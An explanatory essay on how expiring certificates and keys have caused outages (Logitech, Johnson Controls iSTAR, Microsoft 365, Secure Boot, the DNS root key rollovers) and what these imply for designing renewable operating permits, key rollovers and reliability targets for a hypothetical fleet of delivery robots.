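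The lapse, which Santucci called "an inexcusable mistake", also stopped the programs from downloading or installing updates. Logitech had a fix but couldn't deliver it through its usual channel, so users had to learn about the problem elsewhere, download a new installer and run it themselves. The company warned them not to uninstall the old programs first, because they might lose their customised settings.

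The damage was limited in other ways. The Windows versions kept working, and the mice still worked with their default settings. The repair was also a small job for each user, who was sitting in front of the affected computer. A robot fleet would be harder to repair by hand. If a technician can visit 20 robots a day, a fleet of 10,000 would take 500 working days, or ten weeks for a team of ten working five days a week.

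### Door controllers that work until they disconnect

An expired certificate may not affect a device until its connection is next interrupted. Johnson Controls makes iSTAR controllers, which manage access to buildings and connect to a central server called C•CURE 9000. The default certificate for those connections expired on 18 February 2026. According to Johnson Controls' *C•CURE 9000 v3.10.1*, a page of product bulletins, a controller that is online when the certificate expires keeps working but cannot reconnect after any later interruption.

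The delay makes the fault hard to recognise. On 19 February the site may look healthy. If a network switch restarts in April, every controller behind it loses contact, and the staff may not connect the outage with a date two months earlier. If the controllers keep opening doors from a stored list of badges, the failure could also be a security problem, because a badge that the office cancels during the outage would still work.

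For a designer who wants a device to stop, the same behaviour is a loophole. Suppose a robot shows its certificate only when it opens a connection, and the server lets it run as long as that connection lasts. A thief could keep the robot running past the end date by never letting it disconnect. Of these incidents, this one best illustrates how a device can fail to stop when it should. To prevent that, the device or its server has to check the date during a connection as well as at the start.

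Johnson Controls reported the flaw to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Johnson Controls iSTAR* (2025) appeared on 4 December 2025, 76 days before the expiry, and lists users in energy, transport and government worldwide. The flaw also has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-61736* (2025), which sets out three repairs:

- The owner can install a new certificate under the existing version of TLS, the protocol that protects the connection. This is the quickest repair and needs no software upgrade, but it has to reach all the controllers at the same time and briefly interrupts the system.
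- The owner can move to a newer version of TLS, one group of controllers at a time. This causes less disruption but needs recent software, and three of the five affected models do not support it.
- The owner can replace old controllers with new hardware, which Johnson Controls recommends for smaller systems because of the limited time.

An owner with a large site and old controllers therefore had to either change every unit at once or buy new ones. Although Johnson Controls could warn everyone well in advance, it had no way to let owners make the quick repair a few units at a time.

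The warnings disagreed about which versions were affected. CISA and the catalogue describe them as those "prior to TLS 1.2", while the maker's bulletins describe controllers that use TLS 1.2 in its default mode. The bulletins are probably right, since the recommended repairs include a new certificate for TLS 1.2, but an owner who read only the catalogue might have concluded that a vulnerable system was safe. False warnings were also a problem, because staff who see them every day may ignore a real one. Johnson Controls' *iSTAR Journal Message “Certificate will expire in X days” after Certificate Switch* describes customers who kept receiving expiry warnings after they had successfully changed to a new certificate.

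A bulletin from Johnson Controls (2026) confirms that the certificate expired on the planned date. The notices describe how the product behaves but do not report an outage at a particular site, so they are good evidence of a failure mechanism but not of how much harm it caused.

### Old equipment and expired roots

With the Chromecast, a server rejected the device, but a device can also reject its server if the root certificate that serves as its trust anchor has expired. According to Urgent Communications' *Expiring root certificates threaten IoT in the enterprise* (2022), roots typically last 20 to 25 years and the encrypted web dates from around 2000, so many early roots are now expiring.

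A root certificate that many devices used to verify certificates from Let's Encrypt, a very large certificate authority, expired on 30 September 2021. It belonged to another authority, IdenTrust, which had vouched for Let's Encrypt with its own signature. Several internet services broke, even though Let's Encrypt had long been telling its customers to switch to a newer certificate. Phones and laptops usually receive new roots in regular updates, but a factory machine may stay in use for 20 years or more, and its owner may have no practical way to update it.

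The repair is difficult for the same reason as at Logitech. The device needs a new root certificate before it will trust the server, but it would get that certificate from the server. Someone has to deliver it another way, such as on a memory stick if the device has a port for one.

Kevin Bocek of Venafi told Urgent Communications that such devices "essentially become bricks". This is too strong for equipment that works without a connection, such as a monitor that can still show readings on its own screen. It is more accurate for a robot that needs a renewed permit, because the robot eventually stops if it loses contact with the permit server. Venafi also sells certificate management software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Most survey figures on how often expired certificates cause outages also come from certificate vendors, so the same caution applies to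 them.

### An outage whose cause is still uncertain

On 31 August 2026, users of Microsoft 365, an online office suite, began to lose access to email. The outage spread to file storage, the Teams messaging service and the Copilot AI assistant, and Microsoft took about three days to restore everything. There is little evidence that an expired certificate caused the outage, although many commentators blamed one.

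The theory goes back to an error message reproduced in Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026), a blog post from the first evening. A reader received the message, which identified a particular certificate as expired, when he tried to change a customer's settings. The post's headline gives a forgotten renewal as the cause, but the text presents this only as what the error messages suggest.

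Microsoft gave a vaguer explanation. Its status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026), gave the preliminary cause as "a core authentication configuration" that several services shared. Messageware, which sells security software for Microsoft's email servers, found the certificate theory plausible but noted that Microsoft had not confirmed it. A later account, Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow*, mentions a post-incident report from Microsoft in September but says the public summary does not identify an expired certificate as the cause.

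The error message is fairly strong evidence that some part of the system encountered an expired certificate, but it doesn't show why. A configuration error could have blocked a renewal, or pointed the services to an old certificate after a new one was ready, in which case both explanations would be partly right. This outage can't be counted as a confirmed certificate failure without better evidence.

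The Microsoft outage is still a useful example of authentication failing on a large scale. According to Messageware, it spread so far because the affected services all depend on one identity system. Some administrators could not sign in to the console they would have used to investigate. Microsoft also found that its repair had missed less than 1% of its infrastructure, which kept some people out of Outlook for longer. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, a repair that fails on 1% leaves 100 to fix individually.

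A certificate had definitely expired in an earlier and much smaller Microsoft failure. ITPro's *Microsoft Exchange admin portal taken offline due to expired certificate* describes how administrators of Microsoft's email service found a browser warning in place of their portal one Sunday morning. The repair was simple because Microsoft ran the website itself and could install a new certificate without visitors having to change anything on their own computers.

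Keys can also fail for reasons other than expiry. In March 2021, customers had trouble signing in to Microsoft's services, and to other companies' applications that used the same sign-in system, for about 14 hours. Microsoft's early root cause analysis, *Preliminary RCA* (2021), attributes the problem to an error in key rotation, the routine replacement of old keys with new ones. Replacing keys early to prevent expiry therefore carries its own risk.

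### Accidents as evidence

These stops were unplanned, which limits what a designer can conclude from them. They show in detail how an expiry spreads through a product and what gets in the way of a repair. But designers can't use them to estimate how often a deliberate mechanism would fail, because timely renewals don't make the news and the number of them is unknown.

Designers who deliberately build in a time limit know that the device will expire, so they can choose a safe state, send warnings and test the renewal. If such a robot stopped unexpectedly, its makers would probably check the dates first, whereas O2 did not know that its software contained a certificate.

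A robot that renews its permission daily would also face many more deadlines, about 3,650 in ten years compared with one for the Chromecast's intermediate certificate. But daily use tests the renewal process constantly, so if it breaks, the operator finds out within a day or so, while the people who built it are still around. The greater danger comes from rare deadlines higher in the certificate chain, such as the expiry of an intermediate certificate last renewed by staff who have since left.

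These cases also provide little evidence about whether a check would stop a thief with tools and a reason to bypass it. The checks stopped honest owners who, as far as the accounts show, waited for an official repair.

### Recurring causes

The same few mistakes appear in several of the incidents, although no incident shows all of them clearly.

| Cause | O2 and Ericsson | Chromecast | Logitech | iSTAR controllers |
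|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who could act was tracking the date | Yes, at O2; unclear at Ericsson | Apparently | Apparently | No; public warnings came at least 76 days earlier |
| The certificate was buried in software | Yes | Partly; it sat above the devices' own certificates | Yes | Partly; it was a default that owners may never have looked at |
| The repair channel needed the expired certificate | No sign of this | Only after a reset | Yes | Probably, once a controller had disconnected |
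| A reset or removal made recovery harder | No sign of this | Yes | Yes; removing the programs could lose settings | Unknown |
| Many units shared one date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simplest of these mistakes is failing to record the expiry date. O2 is the clearest case, because Ofcom established that the operator did not know about the certificate. Cluley suggests that nobody at Google had renewed the Chromecast certificate since the launch, but this is an outsider's inference, and somebody may have recorded the date and failed to act on it. Even a well-known expiry date can lead to failures when thousands of customers have to act and don't read the warnings, as happened with the root certificate that expired in September 2021.

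A robot has more expiry dates to record than the one on its permit. It may also depend on its own certificate, the intermediate certificate above it, the certificates of the permit and update servers, and whatever its suppliers have put inside their modules. Different teams or companies are likely to manage these, and anyone relying on a list that omits one will be falsely reassured.

A person who checks the certificates on a company's servers won't find one embedded in software. When that certificate expires and the program crashes, engineers have no obvious reason to suspect a date. O2 and Ericsson needed 12 hours to find a fix, which is consistent with this, although the time also included work on the fix itself. Replacing an embedded certificate usually means building, testing and installing a new version of the program, which takes longer than changing a separate file.

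When the affected devices are out of reach, the choice of repair channel probably matters more than the speed of diagnosis. Logitech had a working patch that its own updater could not install. Google could repair most Chromecasts remotely because the firmware channel did not depend on the expired certificate. A robot's designer therefore needs to know which repair channels would still work after each certificate expires, because if none would, someone will have to visit every robot.

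Resetting a device can close the channel that a remote repair would have used. The designer is more at fault for this than the owner, who is following the usual advice for a device that has stopped working. More people reset their devices while the company is still looking for the cause. Suppose depot staff reset 300 of the 10,000 hypothetical robots before head office tells them to stop. A remote repair then reaches 9,700 robots, and the other 300 need visits from a technician, which take 15 days at 20 visits a day. An early message telling people not to reset their devices can prevent much of this work, even before a repair is ready.

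In every one of these cases, many units shared an expiry date, which turned a small mistake into a large outage. The only connection between Ericsson's customers in different countries was the version of the software they ran. Sharing a date can be reasonable, because one intermediate certificate for a whole product line is easier to guard and manage than many. But it makes the time to repair far more important than the average reliability of each device.

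The invented fleet shows how quickly the number of stopped robots can rise once permits start to expire. Suppose the robots renew once a day, at times spread evenly through the day, and each can always run for three days without a renewal. When the permit service starts to reject every request, each robot has between three and four days left. An outage as long as O2's would stop none of them. If the repair took three and a half days, 5,000 robots would stop. If it took four days, all 10,000 would stop, and the Chromecast repair took at least that long.

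Even this margin exists only if the expired certificate affects new renewals but not the permit the robot already holds. Some designs recheck the whole certificate chain each time the robot starts. If the expired certificate is in that chain, a robot with three days left on its permit stops at its next restart. If robots check the chain continuously, the entire fleet stops within moments of the expiry, as O2's data services did.

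## Replacing keys before the deadline

Suppose the root certificate that the 10,000 robots use as their trust anchor expires in a year. The company can create a new one in an afternoon, but can't rely on it until the robots have stored it. Engineers call this replacement a *rollover*, and most of the work goes into reaching the last few hundred robots.

### The order of the steps

1. Record every end date in the system, with the name of someone responsible for acting on it.
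2. Deliver the new trust anchor while the old one still works. A robot accepts the new anchor because the company signs it with the old key, and from then on it accepts signatures from either.
3. Measure how many devices hold the new anchor.
4. Switch to signing permits with the new key.
5. Retire the old key. The robots delete the old anchor, and the company destroys the private key.

If the company starts signing with the new key before it delivers the new anchor, the robots reject every new permit. They also reject the new anchor if the company signs it only with the new key. The company can switch back while the old key is valid, but after that somebody has to visit each robot. If the company retires the old anchor before it switches keys, the server keeps signing with a key the robots have deleted, and all 10,000 robots fail to renew, including those that installed the new anchor correctly.

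Switching keys before checking how many robots have the new anchor might go well, but the company learns which robots lack it only when they stop. If 96% have it, the other 400 robots stop as their permits run out, and one technician making 20 visits a day needs 20 days to reach them. If the list of end dates is incomplete, the company may replace the root on time and still have the fleet stop because an unlisted intermediate certificate expired.

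A permit server that answers each robot separately doesn't have to switch them all to a new key on the same date. Each renewal request can list the anchors the robot holds, and the server can sign its reply with a key the robot will accept. Robots that still lack the new anchor must get it before the old key's end date. This gradual method doesn't help if someone has stolen the old key, because the robots then need to stop trusting it quickly.

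### The Secure Boot certificates of 2011

Microsoft has been replacing the Secure Boot certificates on Windows PCs of many makes and ages. Secure Boot, a feature of a PC's firmware, checks the signatures on start-up software before running it. According to Microsoft (2025), all Windows devices since Windows 8, which introduced the feature, have carried the same Microsoft certificates, and these expire on three dates in 2026.

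| Certificate from 2011 | End date | Purpose | Replacement from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Enrollment Key | 24 June 2026 | Signs changes to the lists of allowed and blocked start-up software | One certificate |
| UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Signs other companies' start-up software and the software built into add-in cards | Two certificates, one for each purpose |
| Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | Signs the Windows boot loader, the program that starts Windows | One certificate |

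The certificate that authorises changes to the lists has the earliest end date, in June. If PCs enforced these dates strictly, the October certificate would have had to be replaced by then. A list of end dates should therefore also show which key authorises each replacement.

Microsoft also used the replacement to split one certificate into two, so a PC that needs to trust an add-in card no longer has to trust other companies' boot loaders. A robot company could do the same when it replaces its keys, for example by giving permits and software updates separate keys.

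Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes delivering the new certificates to supported PCs through regular monthly updates. Notebookcheck reports that the rollout through Windows Update began in January and advanced with each update. Many PCs made since 2024, and almost all those shipped in 2025, already had the new certificates, according to Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations*.

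Replacement certificates were harder to deliver to older machines. Some need new firmware first, which the manufacturer may offer only while it still supports the model. Ordinary support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, and Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks* explains that Windows 10 users have to enrol in an extended update programme to receive the certificates. The PCs most likely to miss the replacement are therefore those that get the least attention from their owners and makers.

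A PC that doesn't get the new certificates before the old ones expire still starts, runs its programs and installs ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). The firmware keeps the old certificates and evidently doesn't reject them for being out of date, so a boot loader that Microsoft signed years ago still passes the check. But Microsoft will sign future boot software with the new keys, and a PC without the new certificates can't verify it. That PC misses later fixes to the boot process and additions to the list of blocked software, so it becomes less secure as attackers find new flaws. Microsoft advises against turning Secure Boot off to get around the problem, since that removes the existing protection too.

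The June dates seem to have passed without reports of large numbers of PCs failing to start, which fits Microsoft's description. The lack of reports is weak evidence of how many PCs received the new certificates, because a PC without them looks the same to its owner as one with them. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a count.

A robot could reasonably be just as lenient about the certificates for its start-up software, since it has to start before it can receive a repair. But it should strictly enforce the end date on its permit, or it would never stop.

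### Windows Update in 2027

The next set of certificates matters more for repairs, because PCs use them to confirm that they have reached Microsoft's genuine update servers. These certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, after which a PC without the replacements can't connect to Windows Update. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) sets out what each version of Windows needs.

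| Windows version | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 version 25H2 and later | None | None |
| Windows 11 version 24H2; Windows Server 2025 | Install the September 2025 security update or a later one | 19 June 2027 |
| Other supported Windows 11 versions; supported Windows 10 versions; Windows Server 2022 | Install the July 2026 security update or a later one | 19 June 2027 |
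| Windows 10 Enterprise 2019 LTSC (a long-support edition); Windows Server 2019 and 2016 | Install the July 2026 security update or a later one | 17 May 2027 |
| Unsupported versions | Upgrade to a supported version | Before the certificates expire |

Most supported PCs that install their monthly updates will get the replacement keys automatically. The problem is machines that have fallen behind on updates. For example, a laptop on the 2019 edition that is stored from June 2026 to June 2027 will miss the whole period in which it could have updated itself.

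A PC that has missed the update can still be repaired. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that an administrator can download the update from Microsoft's online catalogue or distribute it with the organisation's own tools, after which a supported PC can connect again. Organisations that run their own Windows update server avoid the problem. Logitech's users also had to install a repair by hand, but Microsoft published its instructions seven months before the earlier date. A delivery robot has no keyboard or web browser, so its designer would have to provide a port or a local wireless link for the same kind of repair.

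### Postponing the internet's root key

Sometimes a measurement shows that the devices aren't ready, and the operator has to decide whether to go ahead anyway. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, faced this decision in 2017.

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a network address. Servers called resolvers look up the addresses for users, and many check signatures on the answers. The chain of signatures ends at a single root key, which each of these resolvers stores as its trust anchor. ICANN had used the same root key since 2010 and planned to change it for the first time on 11 October 2017.

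Shortly before then, some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they held. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), the reports came from a fairly small group and were hard to interpret. Some listed keys that nobody had ever used for the root. Reports from a single network address sometimes included the new key and sometimes only the old one, which can happen when several resolvers share the address.

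ICANN postponed the change. *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (CircleID, 2017) explains that Verisign, which works with ICANN on the root zone, supported the decision because the reports gave a minimum figure for how much might break. There was also no urgent security reason to change the key. The delay was initially three months but grew to a year. During that time, engineers studied the reports and contacted developers who had not added the new key to their software and operators whose resolvers seemed to lack it.

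The switch went ahead on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) says that staff expected some operators to be unprepared no matter what outreach ICANN did. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018), a statement issued four days after the switch, describes minimal disruption. The few problems were far below the threshold the technical community had set for going back to the old key. A robot company should also choose such a threshold in advance, and it has to keep the old anchor on the robots for some time after the switch so that it can go back.

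How much the extra year helped is hard to judge, since nobody knows what would have happened if the switch had gone ahead in 2017. But the delay was easy because the old root key had no built-in end date. A company whose certificate expires in December can't postpone an October switch by a year. To have that option, it would have to schedule the switch at least a year before the certificate expires.

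### The root key change of 2026

To prepare for the next key change, ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the secure hardware protecting it had reached the end of its support. The list of dates should therefore also include the end of support for key-storage hardware.

Engineers generated another key in April 2024 and published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025. A resolver that updates itself has to see the new key, signed by the old one, for 30 days before trusting it. This gives people time to notice a false replacement published by someone who has stolen the old key. The share of reporting resolvers with the new key jumped in February 2025, when the 30 days ended. After about 500 days it was above 95%, and it had risen along nearly the same curve as in the previous rollover.

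This time the measurements supported going ahead, although they covered only resolvers that send reports. The Czech news item *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery*, from Root.cz, warns that a resolver can also lose a key it once had if a migration or update wipes its stored state. Other resolvers can't save the key because the program lacks permission to write to the folder. Before the switch, ICANN told administrators to check by hand and warned that users of a validating resolver without the new key would be unable to look up any names.

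ICANN switched keys on 11 October 2026 as planned. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that the change was complete but that it had received reports of affected systems and was still assessing them.

Five per cent of the invented fleet would be 500 robots, but the company has a list of serial numbers, so it can check individual robots instead of relying on a percentage. If 9,000 robots report and 99% of those have the new anchor, that accounts for 8,910 robots. The other 1,090 either lack the anchor or haven't reported, and the company should treat them all as unprepared until it knows more. Because a robot may have stored a key that its software fails to use, the company can also test the anchor by sending each robot a harmless message signed with the new key and asking for a reply.

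The old root key is scheduled to stay in the root zone until 22 March 2027, although resolvers will receive a signal to stop trusting it on 11 January, according to *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page from IANA, the ICANN service that manages the key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the deletion of the key itself for 29 April and the creation of its successor for the next day.

Some devices never delete the old key. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still held the original 2010 key more than seven years after ICANN revoked it. A robot that keeps an old anchor works normally, so nobody has a reason to check it. But anyone with a copy of the old private key could still sign permits for that robot, so the company should measure deletions of old keys as carefully as deliveries of new ones.

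IANA now aims to change the key every three years and to publish each new key about two years in advance. This gives devices that are slow to update time to install the new key, and a replacement is ready if something goes wrong with the current one.

### Shorter lives for web certificates

Many devices connect to their maker's servers the way a browser connects to a website, using a certificate from a public authority. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, is shortening the maximum life of these certificates. The limit was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200 days for new certificates. It falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029.

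A device that trusts public certificates is subject to this schedule, even if its maker never agreed to it. If the permit server uses a public certificate, the company will have to replace it about eight times a year from 2029. If the company replaces each certificate after two-thirds of its life, it will have about 16 days to fix a failed replacement before the old certificate expires. The company has to automate this, because a person who does it eight times a year for a decade will eventually miss one.

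Replacing the server's certificate doesn't affect a robot that checks the whole chain up to a root it already holds. Some developers instead store a copy of the server's own certificate in the device, which then accepts no other. With 47-day certificates, such a device would need an update every few weeks. A robot that checks the whole chain needs updates far less often, but it eventually needs new roots.

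Shorter certificate lifetimes also make a wrong clock a bigger problem. A robot whose clock is 60 days slow may accept a 398-day certificate if the authority issued it more than 60 days ago, but it will reject every unexpired 47-day certificate as not yet valid.

The manufacturer can avoid the schedule by running its own certificate authority for permits and updates, since the Forum's limits apply only to publicly trusted certificates. It then chooses its own end dates, but it has to guard the root key and carry out every rollover itself. This is probably worth the work for robots that stop without a renewal. The manufacturer can keep public certificates for its customer website.

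### Stock, spares and a ten-year anchor

A robot stored in a warehouse doesn't receive the company's messages, so the trust anchor installed at the factory may no longer be the right one when a customer opens the box. The calendar below is for an invented robot that may spend up to 18 months on the shelf before a customer switches it on. Its trust anchor, A, lasts ten years, and the replacement is B.

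| Date | Event | Time left on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The company creates A | 10 years |
| 1 January 2028 | The first robots leave the factory | 9 years |
| 1 July 2029 | The last of that batch reach customers | 7.5 years |
| 1 January 2033 | The company creates B, installs both anchors in all new robots and spare computers, and starts sending B to working robots | 4 years |
| 1 July 2034 | The last robots built with only A leave the shelf and download B | 2.5 years |
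| 1 January 2035 | The company lists every robot and spare part still without B and sends technicians | 2 years |
| 1 January 2036 | The server starts signing with B | 1 year |
| 1 July 2036 | Robots delete A | 6 months |
| 1 January 2037 | A expires | None |

If the company did nothing, a new robot first switched on in July 2034 would work for only two and a half years. Its anchor would already have been six years old when the factory built the robot in January 2033, and the robot would then have spent a year and a half on the shelf.

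A robot may stay boxed for 18 months after it is built, so the factory has to start installing B at least 18 months before the switch, by 1 July 2034. If it waited until January 2035, some robots without B would come out of their boxes in mid-2036, when the server no longer signs with A. The calendar starts in 2033 to allow for slow sales and for owners who put a robot away soon after buying it. If the robots had to watch a new anchor for 30 days before trusting it, as DNS resolvers do, they would need an extra 30 days.

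Spare parts can sit unused for much longer than 18 months. A main computer built in 2032 may stay in a repair shop until 2038, and a robot repaired with it won't be able to renew its permission. The company can update its stock by hand before the switch. At 10 minutes each, 500 spare computers would take about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks for one person. The company first has to know where they all are, which is harder if independent repairers have bought some.

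The company could avoid much of this by creating B in 2027 and putting both public keys in every device from the start. A robot that was switched off for the whole rollover would still have the right anchor. The company would have to store B's private key separately from A's so that a thief could not take both at once. B would also need a later end date than A, and its algorithm would be several years old before anybody used it.

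Some devices will stay off for longer than any sensible overlap between old and new keys. A DNS resolver switched off before January 2025 and restarted after 11 October 2026 would miss all 21 months in which the old key could be used to verify the new one. IANA also publishes the trusted keys in a file with a separate signature, so an operator can install the new key without relying on the old one.

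Before destroying A's private key, the company could use it to sign a message introducing B to the robots. A robot switched on in 2039 can check the signature against its stored copy of A, provided its software allows it to use an expired anchor for this one purpose. If C has replaced B by then, the robot checks two messages in turn, one introducing B and one introducing C. Someone who stole A's key before it was destroyed, or who later breaks the algorithm, could introduce a false anchor. Requiring a technician to approve the step on the robot would make that harder. The method doesn't help someone who steals only a robot, because the server can still refuse a permit to a robot reported stolen.

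### When an update may interrupt work

If the new trust anchor is an elliptic-curve public key, the key and the signature that authenticates it take up about 130 bytes, which is less than a single text message can carry. The robot can store them without stopping work. Updates to the navigation model or the operating software are much larger and usually need a restart, so someone has to decide when to allow it.

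In most cases the robot can download the update during the day, write it to a spare area of memory and restart on its charger at night. If the robot charges for four hours and the restart takes five minutes, it loses no working time. It should check first that it has enough battery power to finish, and it should keep the old version until the new one has started successfully. It should also check that its certificates will still be accepted after the restart, because if it rechecks its whole chain only at startup, a routine update could otherwise cause a wrongful stop.

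Interrupting a delivery to update the robot makes sense only if running the old software until the next charge would do more harm than stopping. A new anchor will almost never justify an interruption, because the company has months or years to deliver it. A flaw that makes the robot fail to detect pedestrians probably does, although even then the robot should clear the crossing and move aside before it restarts. Devices such as pacemakers are never idle, so a clinician has to choose when to update them and watch the patient during the update.

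Owners often have good reasons to delay an update, but some will delay it forever if they can. A device could let them wait up to perhaps 14 days and then install the update at the next charge, which would let a shop get through its busiest week. A robot that hasn't returned to its charger by then needs attention for other reasons too.

### Updates as a condition of renewal

The company could go further and refuse to renew the permit of any robot that has not installed an update. This is the strongest way to remove a dangerous version, and it works even when owners ignore messages. It also helps with a rollover, because a robot without the new anchor will stop after the switch anyway. Refusing renewal six months earlier reveals the problem while the old key still works and the repair is easy.

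But under this condition, every failed update causes a wrongful stop. If 2% of the robots can't install a new version because their memory is full or their connection is too slow, 200 working robots stop, perhaps over a change that has nothing to do with safety. A robot on a poor connection may be able to receive a short permit but not a two-gigabyte update. Some owners, such as hospitals, also need to test new software before they use it. If the update is faulty, the condition forces it onto robots whose owners would have waited. Microsoft chose a gentler approach with Secure Boot, where a PC without the new certificates keeps working but carries more risk. That approach is easier to defend for a computer on a desk than for a machine moving among pedestrians.

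A narrower rule seems better. The company can require the new anchor for renewal because it is small, doesn't change how the robot drives and is necessary for any later permit. It should require other updates only when running the old version would do more harm than stopping the robot, and it should judge each update separately.

Even for the anchor, the company should try other methods before refusal. If it knows which 400 robots lack the anchor and can get to them, it can send a technician while they are still working. Refusal is useful mainly when a customer won't bring a robot in or answer the phone. The company can then apply the condition to 20 robots a day, the most its technician can repair, starting with those whose owners have had the most warnings.

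## Proving reliability and preventing fleet-wide stops

If all 10,000 robots in the hypothetical fleet stop at once, one technician needs 500 working days to visit them, even if the fleet was reliable until then. An average failure rate is therefore not enough to judge a fleet whose permissions expire. Its designer needs a target for wrongful stops, a target for missed stops, and a limit on how many robots any one fault can stop.

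### Two targets that conflict

The designer counts wrongful stops per year of operation, because they can happen on any day, and missed stops per expiry, because they can happen only when a permission ends. The robot company might accept one wrongful stop per robot every ten years and one missed stop in every 1,000 expiries. Across 10,000 robots, that allows 1,000 wrongful stops a year, or about three a day. A stop should count as missed only if the robot is still running a few minutes after the grace period ends, to allow for clock error.

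Changes that reduce one error tend to increase the other. Lengthening the permit can do this, and so can adding a second timer to the robot. Suppose the robot's timer fails to expire 1 time in 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of expiring too early, and the designer adds another of the same kind. If either timer can cut the motors, the robot misses a stop only when both fail, but the chance of an early stop roughly doubles. If the motors stop only when both timers have expired, early stops almost disappear, but missed stops roughly double.

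| Arrangement | Missed stops per 1,000 expiries | Wrongful stops per million robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| One timer | 10 | 1,000 |
| Two timers, either can stop the robot | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Two timers, both must agree | 20 | 1 |
| Three timers, two must agree | 0.3 | 3 |

The figures assume that the timers fail independently and that a technician checks them once a year. Using three timers with a majority vote reduces both errors, so a designer who can pay for the extra hardware can partly avoid the trade-off between them.

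### A treaty limit on missed stops

Landmine rules provide a precedent for numerical reliability limits. Under *Amended Protocol II* (1996), an international agreement on mines and booby-traps, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. These limits apply to mines scattered by aircraft or artillery and to hand-laid mines outside marked areas.

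Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be live after a month, but only one after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, they can together meet the four-month limit even if the backup fails in 1 of every 100 mines that need it, since 1% of 10% is 1 in 1,000.

The backup disables the mine by irreversibly using up something it needs, such as its battery. A single fault is less likely to disable both the backup and the self-destruction mechanism, because the backup doesn't depend on a mechanism having to act. A delivery robot can't copy this method directly because its owner recharges the battery every night. The nearest equivalent would be a small sealed battery that powers the permit check and that only the manufacturer can replace. This would suit a robot with a fixed maximum life.

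The protocol sets no limit on mines that destroy themselves too early. A mine that destroyed itself an hour after landing would meet both figures, and this would mainly hurt the army that laid it. A similar rule for pacemakers or cars would be dangerous, because a device that stopped constantly would pass.

Two other provisions carry over better. An army may use longer-lived mines if it fences and marks the area, keeps soldiers watching it, and clears the mines before leaving. A robot in a supervised warehouse could likewise have a looser target for missed stops than one on the street, since a person nearby can switch it off. The protocol also forbids anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tampers with it, if they can keep working after the mine has stopped working. For a robot, this means that every hazardous part has to stop, including a lid motor that could still trap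 a hand after the wheels have locked.

### Failures that the whole fleet shares

If the roughly 10 wrongful stops a day in the first example are unrelated, a day with 30 or more would happen about once in 11,000 years. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault or event that defeats many units, or several safeguards in one unit, at once. A lapsed certificate that stops the whole fleet is an example.

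Many kinds of single failure could stop a whole fleet of robots with expiring permits. The robots may all depend on one permit service, one intermediate certificate, one mobile network and one software version. They may also have counters that overflow at the same time, like the generator control units on the Boeing 787.

Duplicate safeguards are also less effective when they can fail from the same cause. Suppose that 5% of the timer failures in the table come from a software error that affects both timers. With two timers, either of which can stop the robot, missed stops rise from 0.1 per 1,000 expiries to about 0.6. Most of these missed stops come from the shared error, which a third identical timer would not remove. A timer with different software, or a simple circuit without software, would help more.

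A designer can list these causes by asking how many robots would stop if each component outside the robot, or each line of software inside it, failed. If the company's technician can make 20 visits a day and the company will tolerate five days of disruption, no single fault should stop more than 100 robots. Very few fleets with a central permit service could meet that limit without special measures.

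### Spreading the renewals

The cheapest measure is to spread renewals through the day. Suppose they are spread evenly over the renewal interval *r*, and each robot is sure to survive an outage of length *D*. When the permit service fails, the time the robots have left is spread evenly between *D* and *D* + *r*. After an outage of length *x*, the share of the fleet that has stopped is

(*x* − *D*) / *r*, for *x* between *D* and *D* + *r*

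No robots stop before *D*, and the whole fleet has stopped by *D* + *r*. With *D* = 3 days and *r* = 1 day, an outage of 3 days and 6 hours stops a quarter of the fleet, or 2,500 robots. Once the stops begin, about 417 robots stop every hour.

Spreading the renewals doesn't reduce the average number of stops. If every robot renewed at 3 a.m., the same outage, starting at a random time, would have a 1 in 4 chance of stopping all 10,000 robots and would otherwise stop none, so the average would still be 2,500. With staggered renewals, the outage always stops a quarter of the fleet. Staggering is better if 10,000 stopped robots do more than four times the harm of 2,500, which is probably true on city streets.

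Staggering renewals through the day also reveals a service failure sooner, because about seven robots contact the service every minute and an operator can notice the failure almost at once. If all the robots renew at 3 a.m. and the service fails at 4 a.m., the operator may not notice until the next renewal, 23 hours later, and lose that time for a repair.

The company can also stagger certificate expiry dates. It could use ten intermediate certificates, each covering 1,000 robots and expiring a month apart. If someone forgets to renew one, 1,000 robots stop and the company has a month to check the next. But the company then has ten dates to track, and staggering doesn't help if all ten certificates depend on one root that expires.

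### Robotaxis that stopped together

In four incidents, many robotaxis stopped at once and disrupted a city. One followed a power cut, one a crowd and one a flood. Baidu had not published the cause of the fourth by September 2026. None of the accounts mentions an expired permit or certificate.

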